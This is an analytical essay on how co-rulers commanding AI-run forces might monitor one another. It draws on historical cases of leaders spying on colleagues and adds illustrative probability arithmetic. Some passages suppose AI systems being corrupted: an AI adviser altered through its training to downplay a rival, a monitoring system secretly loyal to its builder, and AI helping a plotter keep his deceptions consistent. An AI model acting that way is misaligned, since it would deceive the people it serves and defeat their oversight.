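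Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, sent four official letters of complaint to the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, between 13 and 22 June, accusing him of inaction and of complicity because he failed to condemn the attacks. The letters, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), don't accuse inspectors of leaking data. Iran also complained that a critical IAEA report of 31 May had paved the way for the bombing, according to Arab News' *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*.

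Grossi answered that his warnings about Iran's programme "could never be conceived as a justification" for war, Stickings (2025) reported. He later called the claim that his agency had given Israel information to help it attack Iran "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post. The public evidence for a leak is thin, and Israel had other ways to find large, well-known plants. But even without proof, Iran stopped cooperating in July 2025 by passing a law that banned new surveillance cameras, access for inspectors and reports to the agency, according to Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*.

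The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr since the 2025 war. In November, the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran refused to discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks. Iran also worried that someone might misuse information about its programme, for which the United States had offered a reward of up to $20 million. A week later, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's envoy replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. By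 the end of the month, Iran was demanding that the agency condemn the strikes before asking for access, according to Benari's *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (2026).

The attackers can therefore no longer see some of what they most wanted to watch. The agency can no longer verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and doesn't know exactly where a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is. As in the model, Iran has reason to fear that openness would help the next attack, and its opponents have reason to fear what it could do unobserved. If Adler bombed a site that Brandt had opened to him, he could expect to know much less about Brandt afterwards.

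Iran's experience also shows that a ruler is in danger when a rival knows his routine. On 28 February 2026 an Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026) summarises press reports that the CIA had tracked him for months and learned that he would meet senior officials there that morning. Israel had reportedly hacked the city's road cameras years earlier. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman) reports that Israeli analysts used algorithms to model the daily patterns of Khamenei's top bodyguards.

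This depended partly on Iran's own surveillance and not at all on nuclear inspectors. Al Majalla's *Israel's long penetration war pays off* describes how a government programme to install 15,000 AI-powered cameras unintentionally gave Israel a wider view, and how one well-placed camera showed where Khamenei's guards parked. Co-rulers who built a shared feed would collect the same kind of information about themselves, and an outside enemy or an ambitious deputy might get hold of it.

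### What a co-ruler would have to show

The information that shows a co-ruler is acting in good faith may be almost the same information his fellow rulers would need to remove him. Arms inspections can avoid this problem because a government can keep its missiles hundreds of miles from its president, so inspectors can count them without learning where he sleeps.

Adler would want to know Brandt's location, to make sure Brandt isn't meeting Costa in secret or visiting a drone depot at night. But Adler would then also know where to strike. He would want to see Brandt's guards, because robots gathering outside the palace could mean a coup, but he would also learn which entrance has only two guards at four in the morning.

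Succession orders are more complicated. They might say who takes over Brandt's forces if he dies and whether his robots should retaliate. If they would certainly retaliate, Brandt gains by letting Adler know. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state will reveal information that helps it with or without an agreement, so monitoring mostly adds information that hurts it. For example, monitoring might reveal that Brandt's heir is a nephew who would quickly surrender.

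AI command is probably the hardest system to open to inspection safely. To be confident that Brandt hasn't prepared an attack, Adler would have to see the orders Brandt gives, who else can give them, and every change to the permissions. Adler would then also know whose access to block, which approvals take longest, and what the robots do when they lose contact with Brandt. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. If one AI system runs both Brandt's traffic police and his armed robots, Adler may not be able to watch only the dangerous part.

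In the table's terms, this suggests that near-total monitoring would give the watcher a large advantage, quite possibly large enough to rule out an agreement. Nobody has measured this advantage for co-rulers, and its size depends on how much the watcher already knows. Rulers who have worked in the same building for ten years may know one another's habits well enough that cameras add little, but they are less likely to know who holds which keys and permissions.

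### Does equal exposure cancel out?

A supporter of total monitoring could answer that all three rulers would be equally exposed. Adler and Brandt would each know where the other sleeps, so neither would gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman's basic model doesn't cover this case, because only one side arms and only one side watches. In an appendix, they let both sides arm, and their main results still hold.

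The argument fails if the first ruler to use the information wins. In the earlier example, two rulers share control worth 100 and would destroy a fifth of it by fighting. If whoever strikes first wins 55% of the time while both have secrets, striking first is worth 0.55 × 80 = 44, which is less than the 50 each already has. Now suppose both open their records completely, and knowing exactly where to aim raises the first attacker's chance to the 70% assumed earlier. Striking first is then worth 56, so each ruler wants to attack before the other does, even though they are equally exposed. Attacking first becomes better than keeping the peace once the first attacker's chance of winning passes 62.5%.

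Even when a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, equal exposure can lower the level of suspicion at which a ruler would strike, much as fast weapons do. Monitoring might also reduce each ruler's suspicion, so the result depends on whether his suspicion ends up above or below that threshold. If full access cut Adler's suspicion of Brandt from 20% to 10% but lowered his threshold from 33% to 6.7%, he would attack even though he trusted Brandt more.

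Equal exposure does roughly cancel out when each ruler's forces would survive his death and strike back, because knowing where he sleeps is then of little use. It also roughly cancels out when attacks take a long time to prepare. If Adler needed an hour to get his drones ready and Brandt could reach a shelter in ten minutes, Brandt would gain more from seeing the preparations than Adler would from knowing Brandt's address. But total monitoring would also show Adler which shelter Brandt had gone to.

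A third ruler makes equality harder to maintain. If everyone can see that Brandt's command system has a serious flaw, Adler and Costa each have to worry that the other will exploit it first and take over Brandt's robots. Either might attack Brandt just to prevent this, even with nothing against him. They could also agree to attack together, and Brandt's equally detailed knowledge of both of them would be little help against two attackers.

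### Watching and sabotaging rival AI projects

A related debate concerns states racing to build powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

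Coe and Vaynman treat vulnerability as a problem, but the proposal relies on the projects' vulnerability to keep the peace. A state that knows its rivals can see and wreck a dangerous project has less reason to start one, and its rivals have less reason to panic if they can stop it later. But they must judge fairly accurately how close the project is to success. If they see too little, they may miss it or sabotage something harmless. If they see a great deal and the project appears to be weeks from completion, they may decide they have to strike now, which is the danger of pre-emptive war described in the LessWrong essay on AI competition.

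The case for visibility is stronger when it exposes a project than when it exposes a person. After sabotage, a state can restart a training run, and its leaders are still there to complain, retaliate or negotiate. So Adler and Brandt might both be safer if each could see, and if necessary shut down, the data centre where the other trains new military AI. That doesn't mean they would be safer if each could shut down the other's bodyguards. It would be hard to allow one and prevent the other if the same data centre ran both the training and the bodyguards.

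### Settling for less

Rulers who can't safely reveal everything could agree to limit only what is easy to see. Such agreements are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that uncertainty caused by domestic instability can make rivals more willing to cooperate. According to the summary in CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she identifies two ways this happens, one of which is that states hedge against the uncertainty with lightly monitored agreements.

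If Costa fell ill and nobody knew who would take over the network, Adler and Brandt might therefore be more willing to limit their forces than when things were stable. Both would still have to want a deal, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts that condition before any question of enforcement. They could start with whatever is most like a battleship, such as large drones, since each man can count the other's from his own window. Software would be a poor choice, since Brandt could copy an attack program overnight and Adler would have to search every machine Brandt owns to find it.

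## What happened when rulers spied on one another?

Even with limits on large drones, Adler would still wonder what Brandt and Costa say to each other in private. Real rulers with that worry have usually tried to find out in secret. White House tapes and a court verdict document some of these episodes well, but others rest on memoirs, anonymous sources or claims by the accused man's enemies.

### Stalin and his colleagues

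Stalin had little need for hidden microphones, because the security police could follow a Soviet leader's every step just by doing their official jobs. *Stalin i organy gosudarstvennoj bezopasnosti v poslevoennyj period* (Hlevnjuk, 2001) describes how the police guarded the country's leaders, ran their special telephone lines, delivered their coded mail and looked after their country houses. All of this was legal, and the leaders almost certainly knew about it.

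The best-known story of secret bugging is less certain. In 1950 Stalin reportedly ordered the bugging of Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, two of his oldest colleagues. Hlevnjuk takes this from the memoirs of Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior security officer, and cites no document.

Only Stalin saw everything the police produced. When the police built a case against a Politburo member, they sent Stalin interrogation records that they had falsified along lines he had set. He then decided which of his colleagues could read them. The Politburo was formally in charge but had no way to check the evidence. Stalin also had the police arrest his colleagues' relatives and assistants. Molotov abstained when the Politburo voted to expel his wife from the party, but Stalin made him write a humiliating admission of error, and the police arrested her early in 1949.

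Hlevnjuk knows of no serious threat to Stalin's power during his twenty years as dictator. The monitoring may have contributed to that, but so did executions, and it's impossible to tell how much each mattered. Stalin's colleagues were safe only as long as he chose, so they had none of the security co-rulers would want from a monitoring scheme.

Stalin also distrusted the security police. He regularly purged it and brought in party officials to run it, then used it against party officials. In 1948 the Politburo reprimanded the security minister, Viktor Abakumov, for holding a disciplinary trial of two employees without its consent. Abakumov had cleared the trial with the party secretary who supervised his ministry, but Stalin apparently wanted to remind both men that the ministry answered to him. Three years later Abakumov lost his job after a subordinate, Mikhail Ryumin, denounced him. Ryumin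 later testified that he had acted out of fear, because the personnel department had found that he was hiding damaging facts about his relatives.

Replacing the head of security every few years kept any one man from becoming too powerful. But it also gave each new head a reason to fear for his life, since two of his predecessors, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, had been shot. If Adler and Brandt planned to rotate the person who ran their monitoring system, they would have to make sure that person could retire safely.

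### The arrest of Beria

When Stalin died in March 1953, power passed to a small group of oligarchs from the security police, the party apparatus and the state bureaucracy (Löwenhardt, Ozinga and van Ree). This is probably the closest historical match to Adler, Brandt and Costa. Lavrenty Beria took over the interior ministry, which now included the security police, so he controlled the other leaders' bodyguards and telephones as well as prisons and troops.

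Beria's colleagues arrested him on 26 June, less than four months later. The party's Central Committee accused him of using the leaders' bodyguards to spy on them, in a resolution of 7 July that Marxistarkiv's *Sovjetiska partiledningen om utrensningen av Berija* reprints in Swedish. The guards allegedly had to report what each leader did and whom he met, and Beria's men listened to the leaders' telephone calls. He had also told local police chiefs to collect damaging information about party officials. When the police chief in Lvov warned the regional party secretary about this, Beria removed the chief and threatened to turn him into "camp dust".

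The Central Committee is an unreliable source. The same resolution calls Beria an agent of international imperialism and claims that he had worked for a hostile intelligence service in 1919. But the charge about the bodyguards is more believable than the rest, because the system Hlevnjuk describes already existed under Stalin and Beria only had to keep it running.

The Central Committee minutes in *Beria is Condemned*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, give some idea of how Beria's colleagues behaved before his arrest. Nikolai Shatalin, a party official, spoke of "joyous satisfaction" at the arrest, as anyone in that hall would have done. But he also recalled complaining to Nikita Khrushchev that Beria was appointing and dismissing people without permission. Khrushchev had told him that such complaints were just hand-waving in the circumstances. So Khrushchev was hiding his views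 even from a sympathetic colleague, and would have sounded resigned to Beria's power to anyone listening.

This may be why Beria, the best-informed man in the country, walked into a trap. In Khrushchev's recollection, printed in Time's *Khrushchev*, officers waited in a separate room while he denounced Beria at the meeting. Beria grabbed his hand and asked, "What's going on, Nikita?" Khrushchev enjoyed telling this story and may have embellished it. Still, if Beria had known what was coming, he would presumably have stayed away or brought his own men.

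The plotters could avoid Beria's surveillance because it covered their telephones and movements much better than their private conversations, and because they could turn to the army instead of the police. AI monitoring that recorded every room and every command might have closed both gaps, but the plotters would have had more reason to act before Beria finished building it.

Beria's guards had also been watching him. Beria ordered the head of his security detail, who had served him for eighteen years, to destroy his records. The guard kept one list, of women with whom Beria had had relationships, in a jacket pocket and told investigators where to find it. An AI system that manages a ruler's guards would keep far better records, and anyone who captured the system would have all of them.

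Beria's colleagues had him shot in December 1953. It is still unclear whether he was about to move against them, but they may not have needed to know. He could have arrested any of them with little warning, so even a modest suspicion made waiting dangerous.

### The limits after 1953

Stalin's heirs kept the bodyguards, the special telephones and the secret police. The July resolution ordered party organisations to take firm and systematic control of everything the interior ministry did. The Central Committee had already passed a similar resolution in December 1952, with Beria's support, and now accused him of breaking it.

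The KGB took over the security police's work in 1954. In a study of Soviet censorship, Boldovskii (2018) finds that the KGB and the police had to agree any significant measure with the regional party apparatus. Party officials treated uncoordinated action as an attempt to escape their control and stopped it at once. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one often made about the KGB, that it was no longer allowed to spy on senior party officials. It does not show what happened when the officials who gave permission wanted to spy on each other.

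Moscow's arrangements had the same weakness. Vladimir Kuzichkin, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, insisted in Time's *The KGB* that the agency did everything on the Central Committee's orders. Yet according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Party Control* (1997), the Central Committee department that supervised security had only 50 or 60 staff for all its agencies, and probably left the most sensitive decisions about the KGB to a few party secretaries. Ambitious men wanted that responsibility because it brought so much power.

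Party control therefore protected Soviet leaders from a police chief who acted alone, but protected them less from one another. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Khrushchev. Only three of the ten other full members backed him. He survived because he could appeal to the much larger Central Committee and because the army and the security service supported him, though they no longer did in 1964.

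Adler, Brandt and Costa would face this problem whatever voting rule they chose. If any two rulers can order a search of the third's files, they can use the system to prepare his removal. If all three must agree to a search, a plotter can veto the search that would expose him.

### Khrushchev's removal

The fullest account of the 1964 plot against Nikita Khrushchev is *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, by his son Sergei. Sergei writes that one evening in early September he answered the special government telephone and heard a stranger asking for his father. The caller, Vasily Galyukov, had overheard parts of several calls between the politician Nikolai Ignatov and two of the most senior Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny. Galyukov believed they meant to remove Khrushchev before November.

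Sergei Khrushchev told Galyukov to call Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, but Galyukov replied that Semichastny was part of the plot. The two men drove to the woods outside Moscow to talk, and were relieved to see that nobody had followed them. But according to Sergei, the KGB had tapped the lines into the Khrushchevs' apartment, so it knew about the meeting from the start.

Nikita Khrushchev thought Galyukov's story was impossible because the men he had named were too different to work together. The next day Khrushchev mentioned it to Podgorny, one of the men named, who laughed. Khrushchev then left the inquiry to Mikoyan, who questioned Galyukov and made Khrushchev's son Sergei add a statement to the record that nobody doubted the honesty of Brezhnev, Podgorny and the others. Mikoyan hid the signed report under a pile of shirts. Sergei thinks his father didn't want to believe that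 friends of several decades would betray him, and that he was too tired to fight.

Khrushchev failed to act on good information. To illustrate the size of the failure with invented numbers, suppose he thought there was a 1% chance of a plot, and that a warning like Galyukov's was twenty times more likely if there was a plot than if there wasn't. The warning should have raised his estimate to about 17%, enough to justify a discreet inquiry by people who weren't under suspicion, though not arrests. But only the KGB could have checked the story for him, and it was listening to him on behalf of the men he needed to investigate.

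The taps probably made the plot less risky for the plotters. A target who had been warned might have called loyal generals to Moscow, forcing the plotters to either strike early or give up. By listening to the family, they could have learned that their target was doing very little. This is an inference, since Sergei doesn't say what the plotters made of the recordings.

On 12 October the Soviet Union launched a crew of three into orbit while Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea, and nobody telephoned him with the news. That evening Mikhail Suslov, another of the plotters, called and insisted that he return for an urgent meeting. Sergei Khrushchev recalls that when the plane landed in Moscow, the colleagues who usually met his father were missing. Semichastny was waiting on the tarmac with an aide.

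Controlling the telephones may have mattered as much as listening to them. *Khrushchev in retirement* (Farquharson, 2020) quotes the historian Roy Medvedev's account that all the government telephones in Moscow went dead for several hours and flight controllers could not reach the Kremlin about the cosmonauts. Khrushchev's own calls were still getting through on the day of the launch, so the shutdown can't have lasted for the whole operation. But Costa would have the same option, and if one network carried both the monitoring feed and each ruler's commands, he could cut off a colleague's access to both at once.

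Semichastny's support may also have brought in other people. A report in the CIA's *Information of Possible Interest for Dissemination from Project AERODYNAMIC* repeats a story that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, joined only after the plotters told him that Semichastny was with them, and that they used the same tactic on Semichastny. This is third-hand gossip that an American traveller heard from a Soviet Ukrainian, but the tactic is plausible. Someone who will join a plot only if it already has powerful members can be won over by a false claim that it does. A feed that let Malinovsky see what Semichastny had really said would have exposed the bluff, but it would also have shown each man quickly and reliably when the other was willing.

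Khrushchev's successors kept listening to him after he retired. *Khrushchev On Khrushchev*, his son's book, describes how bored guards sometimes put music tapes in the recorders at his new house, which turned the hidden microphones into loudspeakers. The family could hear faint tunes through the walls.

### The Joint Chiefs and the White House

The US military spied on President Nixon, its own commander in chief. Charles Radford, a Navy yeoman, or clerk, worked from September 1970 in an office that linked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, with Nixon's National Security Council. He copied or stole a huge quantity of documents, and two admirals who successively ran the office passed them to the Joint Chiefs, according to the Office of the Historian's *164. Editorial Note*. On one trip he searched the briefcase of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser,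 and kept carbon copies that Kissinger's staff had meant to burn. Declassified White House papers quoted in History News Network's *The Men Who Spied on Nixon* describe him as stealing from "just about every individual" he met on the council's staff.

The Joint Chiefs had reason to be curious, because Nixon and Kissinger made much of their foreign policy in secret, including the opening to China. Admiral Thomas Moorer, their chairman, later said that he had already heard everything in the papers he saw, and that he had returned them. If so, he learned less from the spying than its scale suggests, but he had an obvious interest in playing down what he had gained.

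The White House found out about the spying by accident in December 1971, while looking for the source of leaks to the columnist Jack Anderson. Nixon was shocked and at first wanted to act strongly. The Komisar Scoop's *Do you think “It can’t happen here”?*, which summarises an opinion article about newly unsealed testimony, reports that he and his aides saw the affair as "a federal offense of the highest order". Kissinger thought Moorer should be in jail. He and his deputy, Alexander Haig, had been sending sensitive messages through Moorer's private communication channels and now feared that the military had read those too.

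But Attorney General John Mitchell warned Nixon that a prosecution or public confrontation would set the Joint Chiefs directly against him. Mitchell advised Nixon to "paper this thing over" and send the liaison office back to the Pentagon. Nixon defended Moorer as "too good a man" to dismiss, and Moorer remained chairman until 1974.

This is the best-documented case of high-level spying that didn't lead to a removal. Nixon had little reason to fear that the chiefs would overthrow him, so he could wait, and they could expect to keep their freedom if he found out. Adler had more to fear from a colleague who had read his papers and also commanded the robots outside his office. Trust didn't necessarily survive in Nixon's case, though. He kept the chairman against the wishes of his closest advisers, and all of them now knew that their usual channels might not be secure.

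Historians know what was said because Nixon was secretly recording his own meetings, using a system he had installed and controlled. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over tapes, and one of them destroyed his remaining support in Congress and led to his resignation.

### Bo Xilai's wiretaps

In August 2011 special devices detected a wiretap on a call to China's leader, Hu Jintao, from Ma Wen, an anti-corruption minister who was visiting the city of Chongqing. Ansfield and Johnson reported in *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (2012) that investigators traced the tap to the local authorities under Bo Xilai, the city's party chief, who hoped for a place in the top leadership. Nearly a dozen people with party ties confirmed the wiretapping, but the case is weakly documented because they all spoke anonymously and the party's public account of Bo's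 fall doesn't mention the wiretapping.

The system had begun as a state-funded programme against crime and unrest. Bo's police chief, Wang Lijun, built it to monitor telephones and the internet. One analyst, who got his information from a colonel, said that Bo had tried to tap nearly every senior leader who visited the city, including one who supposedly favoured him. The analyst thought Bo wanted to know exactly what these leaders thought of him.

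That motive could have come from ambition or fear. Bo wanted a top post, so he had reason to find out who stood in his way. Party inspectors were also looking into the past of his police chief, Wang, so Bo had reason to fear that someone was planning to remove him. Leaders in Beijing saw the taps as a direct challenge and a sign of how far he would go for power, and they sent investigators after Wang.

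The pressure then split the two men who ran the system. Wang complained to the party's inspectors twice, first anonymously and then in his own name, that Bo had ordered him to tap central leaders, but they declined to investigate. Bo discovered that Wang had also been tapping him and his wife. In February 2012, after losing his job, Wang fled to an American consulate, where he talked mostly about the death of a British businessman. A court later convicted Bo's wife of murdering him. Bo received a life sentence in 2013 for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power. Party officials had predicted that the charges would omit the wiretaps because publicity would damage the party too much.

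Bo spied on other leaders to reduce his uncertainty about them, but this created a new rival in his own office. A ruler who can't operate a monitoring system himself has to trust whoever does, and Wang, his police chief, knew more about Bo than Bo's enemies did. AI could replace the police chief, but the ruler would still have the same problem if the system were secretly loyal to the person who built it.

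The case also shows how much leaders adapt to surveillance. Ansfield and Johnson write that most telephones in China were so unsafe that officials often passed on important information only in person or in writing. Bo therefore took an enormous risk to listen to a call of Hu's that was unlikely to tell him much, and the attempt itself did the damage.

### Spyware in Athens

The Greek spyware affair has the strongest legal record but leaves the most basic question open. Between 2020 and 2022, someone used Predator spyware against ministers, senior officers, journalists and the leader of an opposition party. Predator gives an intruder access to a phone's microphone, camera and files. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* reports 87 targets, while AFP reports more than 90.

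The targets of the spying in Greece didn't know about it at the time. Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026) reports that its researchers, who study digital spying, published the first evidence of Predator spyware in Greece in late 2021 and later confirmed infections on two victims' phones. After the scandal broke in 2022, the head of the intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned, and the government survived a vote of no confidence.

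In February 2026, an Athens court convicted four business executives connected with the spyware, including Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, which marketed it. The trial took 39 hearings, according to To Vima. The Press Project's *Predator wiretapping trial* reported that the judge sentenced the four to a combined 126 years and eight months, of which each would serve eight years, and suspended the sentences while they appealed. The court also sent the trial records to prosecutors, who had asked for an espionage inquiry into the four and six other people.

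None of this establishes who was behind the surveillance of the ministers. A supreme court prosecutor had earlier found that no government official was involved with Predator, according to OCCRP's *Greek Supreme Court Chief Prosecutor Exonerates Intel Service of Spyware Attack*. Her finding implied that a private company had tapped ministers, prosecutors and tax officials on its own initiative. Many Greeks found that hard to believe, and the court's request for further inquiries suggests that it considered the matter unresolved.

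Not knowing who was listening could be worse for co-rulers than for Greek ministers. If Adler found spyware on his phone, he might suspect Brandt, Costa, a foreign state or an ambitious deputy. Even if Brandt and Costa truthfully denied it, he couldn't tell their denials from lies. The Greek targets could leave the question to journalists, technicians and courts for four years, but Adler has no court to go to and would have to keep working with two men he now suspected.

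### The watching or the watcher?

These rulers may have feared the surveillance itself or the man who controlled it. In the first case, they should have felt safer only when the listening stopped. In the second, they should have felt safer once someone else took control, even if the microphones still worked.

The Soviet record fits the second explanation better. After 1953 the leaders kept the surveillance apparatus but took it from Beria and put it under the party. They also stopped killing one another. Khrushchev gave his defeated rivals of 1957 minor jobs, and the men who removed him in 1964 gave him a pension. The leaders may have been safer partly because the party's joint bodies met regularly again, as we would expect from Boix and Svolik's theory.

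However, Beria also had prisons and troops, so his colleagues might have feared him just as much if he had never tapped a telephone. Comparing how much force each watcher commanded with how the people he watched responded helps separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of force.

| Episode | Who controlled the monitoring | Force the watcher could use | Response of those watched |
|---|---|---|---|
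| Stalin, to 1953 | Stalin | Police, prisons and army | Obeyed him until he died |
| Beria, 1953 | Beria | Police, prisons and ministry troops | Arrested and shot him |
| Khrushchev, 1964 | KGB chief allied with the plotters | Police and guards, with the army's support | Gave up power |
| Nixon, 1970–71 | Joint Chiefs | Army, under strong legal limits | Kept the affair quiet |
| Bo, to 2012 | Bo and his police chief | City police | Investigated and imprisoned him |
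| Greece, 2020–22 | Still disputed | None known | Resignations and a trial |

Fear for one's life appears only in the first three rows, where the watcher could also have arrested people at the top of the state. Spying without that power led to anger, investigations and embarrassment. The danger therefore seems to come from controlling both monitoring and force, as each co-ruler would if the same AI systems did both jobs. Six cases can't prove this, especially since the cases with milder outcomes also had working courts or victims much stronger than the spy.

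The first explanation still accounts for some of what happened. In all the countries with strong secret police, people who thought they were being watched changed how they talked, whoever was in control. Galyukov went to the woods to talk, Mikoyan hid his report, and Chinese officials wrote notes instead of speaking. This made the watched men harder to read. A leader's silence could mean loyalty or caution, so monitoring became less reassuring.

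Agreed limits on spying did better than secret one-way spying, in that Soviet leaders lost their jobs instead of their lives. But a promise not to listen is very hard to check. Suppose Adler's technicians have a 5% chance each month of finding a hidden tap. The tap would have about a 46% chance of lasting fifteen months, which is how long Radford worked in the liaison office before the White House caught him. To be surer that Costa isn't listening, Adler would have to inspect Costa's systems, which would bring back the intrusive monitoring the promise was supposed to avoid. The Soviet limits also restrained violence, and that restraint may be what saved lives.

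### Quiet cases

All six episodes became known because something went wrong. Rulers who spied on each other for years, found nothing alarming and stayed in power together would have had little reason to tell anyone. Radford's spying might also have stayed secret if the White House had not been looking for a newspaper columnist's source.

The historical record can make spying look much more dangerous than it is if historians mostly learn about the cases that ended badly. Suppose that in each of 100 ruling groups, someone secretly spied on a colleague, and that 20 of these cases ended in a coup or an arrest. If historians learn about 90% of those 20 but only 10% of the 80 peaceful ones, they will know of 18 bad outcomes and 8 good ones. Spying will seem to end badly 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. If they learn about only 5% of the peaceful cases, the apparent figure rises to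 82%.

The known cases also include too many leaders who spied and lost, because the outcome affects what evidence survives. Beria's enemies had good reason to publicise his spying within the party, and insiders talked about Bo's taps once he had fallen. Stalin was never overthrown, and the evidence that he bugged Molotov comes from one memoir.

Even a complete list of cases would need a comparison group. Bove and Rivera note that most autocrats who lose power lose it in a coup, so many of these rulers might have fallen without any surveillance. Rulers also tend to spy on colleagues they already distrust, so fear may have been a cause of the spying at least as much as a result of it. Bo reportedly had visiting leaders tapped because he wasn't sure where he stood with them, and Beria's colleagues had spent years watching Stalin destroy people like them.

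None of the six groups had monitoring that was full, equal and open. Stalin's colleagues knew the police were around them but couldn't watch him in return. The Joint Chiefs, Bo and whoever used Predator listened in secret. In 1964 the plotters listened to Khrushchev's family, while he learned about the plot only from a stranger. These cases are fairly good evidence about how Costa's private control of the feed would affect Adler and Brandt, but much weaker evidence about a feed that all three could see, because no one in them had to explain a suspicious recording to colleagues who had heard it at the same time.

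## How could one ruler falsify what the others see?

A shared feed would let Brandt explain a suspicious recording to colleagues who had heard it too, but only if all three believed the recording was real. Costa runs the network that carries the feed, and Adler's drones and Brandt's robots report their own positions. So each ruler could falsify part of what the other two see, and all three know this.

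### Five ways to deceive a watcher

A ruler could leave things out, change records, plant evidence on a rival, stage conversations for the listener, or corrupt the system that interprets the data. Each method needs a different kind of access:

| Method | Example | What the deceiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving things out | Adler's drones stop reporting while they load ammunition | Control of his own sensors |
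| Changing records | Costa moves the time of an order from before an alarm to after it | Access to the stored data |
| Planting evidence | Costa puts a plan to kill Adler on Brandt's computer | Access to the rival's machines |
| Staging conversations | Brandt praises Adler at dinner because Adler is listening | Knowledge of the microphone |
| Corrupting the interpreter | Costa alters Adler's AI adviser so that it plays down what Costa does | Access to the adviser's training or updates |

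Authentication proves where data came from and that nobody changed it on the way, so it mainly helps against altered records. It would not expose a staged dinner, because the recording itself would be authentic.

A ruler can reverse the meaning of evidence just by leaving things out. In the earlier example, a search that found no plan in Brandt's files lowered Adler's suspicion from 5% to 0.7%. Suppose plotters delete their plans before four out of five searches, while loyal colleagues don't delete theirs. Adler would then find a plan in the files of 19% of plotters and 60% of loyal colleagues. Finding nothing would raise his suspicion from 5% to 9.6%, while finding a plan for his own arrest would lower it to 1.6%.

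A forger can provoke an attack without convincing anyone of a plot. If Adler thinks there is a 5% chance that Brandt is plotting and would strike at 6.7%, a planted file only has to seem about 1.4 times as likely to come from a plotter as from a loyal colleague. If he would strike only at 33%, the file would have to seem 9.5 times as likely. At the lower threshold, Costa might be able to start a fight between the other two with a few odd entries in Brandt's calendar.

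### Why people believe what they overhear

Jervis studied this kind of deception in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is a message sent to create an impression, such as a promise or a toast. Sending one takes little effort or sacrifice, so a liar can do it as easily as an honest man. An index is behaviour that observers believe because it seems hard to fake. According to Snyder's profile of the political scientist, *Robert Jervis*, faking it may require too great a sacrifice, or the behaviour may be too much a part of who the actor is. Jervis also examined how people manipulate indices.

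The distinction between signals and indices helps explain why eavesdropping is so attractive. Brandt's remarks to Adler at a cabinet meeting are signals, but his remarks to his wife in the kitchen seem more like indices, because he has no obvious reason to perform for her unless he thinks someone else is listening.

Suppose Adler thinks there is a 10% chance that Brandt is plotting against him, and that in any month 60% of loyal colleagues but only 10% of plotters would say something warm about Adler in private. Overhearing Brandt make such a remark lowers Adler's estimate to 1.8%. Once Brandt knows about the microphone, the remark is much weaker evidence of loyalty, and plotters may be more careful to make it than loyal colleagues are. If 90% of plotters and 70% of loyal colleagues now say something warm, hearing it raises Adler's estimate from 10% to 12.5%.

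Under shared monitoring, rulers need to know what the others can see so they can clear up misunderstandings, but that knowledge also gives them a reason to put on an act in private.

Some indices still work when everyone knows about them. If Brandt sends half his robots away for a month's overhaul, he is weaker while they are gone, whatever his motives. A year of consistent behavior used to be an index of sorts too, because a plotter had to remember what he had told his wife, his deputies and his driver. An AI adviser could keep track of what he had told each of them and write memos to match, so a long, consistent record may become weaker evidence of loyalty.

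People also differ in what they find convincing. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and the interests and routines of organisations influence which signs of an adversary's intentions observers believe, so political leaders and their intelligence services may rely on different signs. A forger who knew which signs Adler trusts could concentrate on faking those, even if Adler's analysts would give them little weight.

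### The Sledgehammer files

In 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf published what looked like a 2003 plan by senior officers to overthrow the government. The plot, known as Sledgehammer, supposedly included bombing two mosques in Istanbul. Much of the evidence was on CDs that a journalist had given to prosecutors. Investigators later found similar files on a hard disk at a naval base and on a flash drive in a defendant's home. According to Turkey's top appeals court, 367 people stood trial and the trial court convicted 325 of them in September 2012 (Yargıtay, 2021).

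Part of the story was true. In March 2003 the First Army, based in Istanbul, held a seminar on an imaginary crisis that combined fighting in northern Iraq, clashes with Greece and Islamist riots in Istanbul. The defendants confirmed the recordings of the seminar. Officers talked about martial law, detaining people who might pose a threat, and taking over local councils. One commander reported that his staff had listed Istanbul's premises down to the bakeries and pastry shops. A politician who heard this would have had reason to worry even without forgeries.

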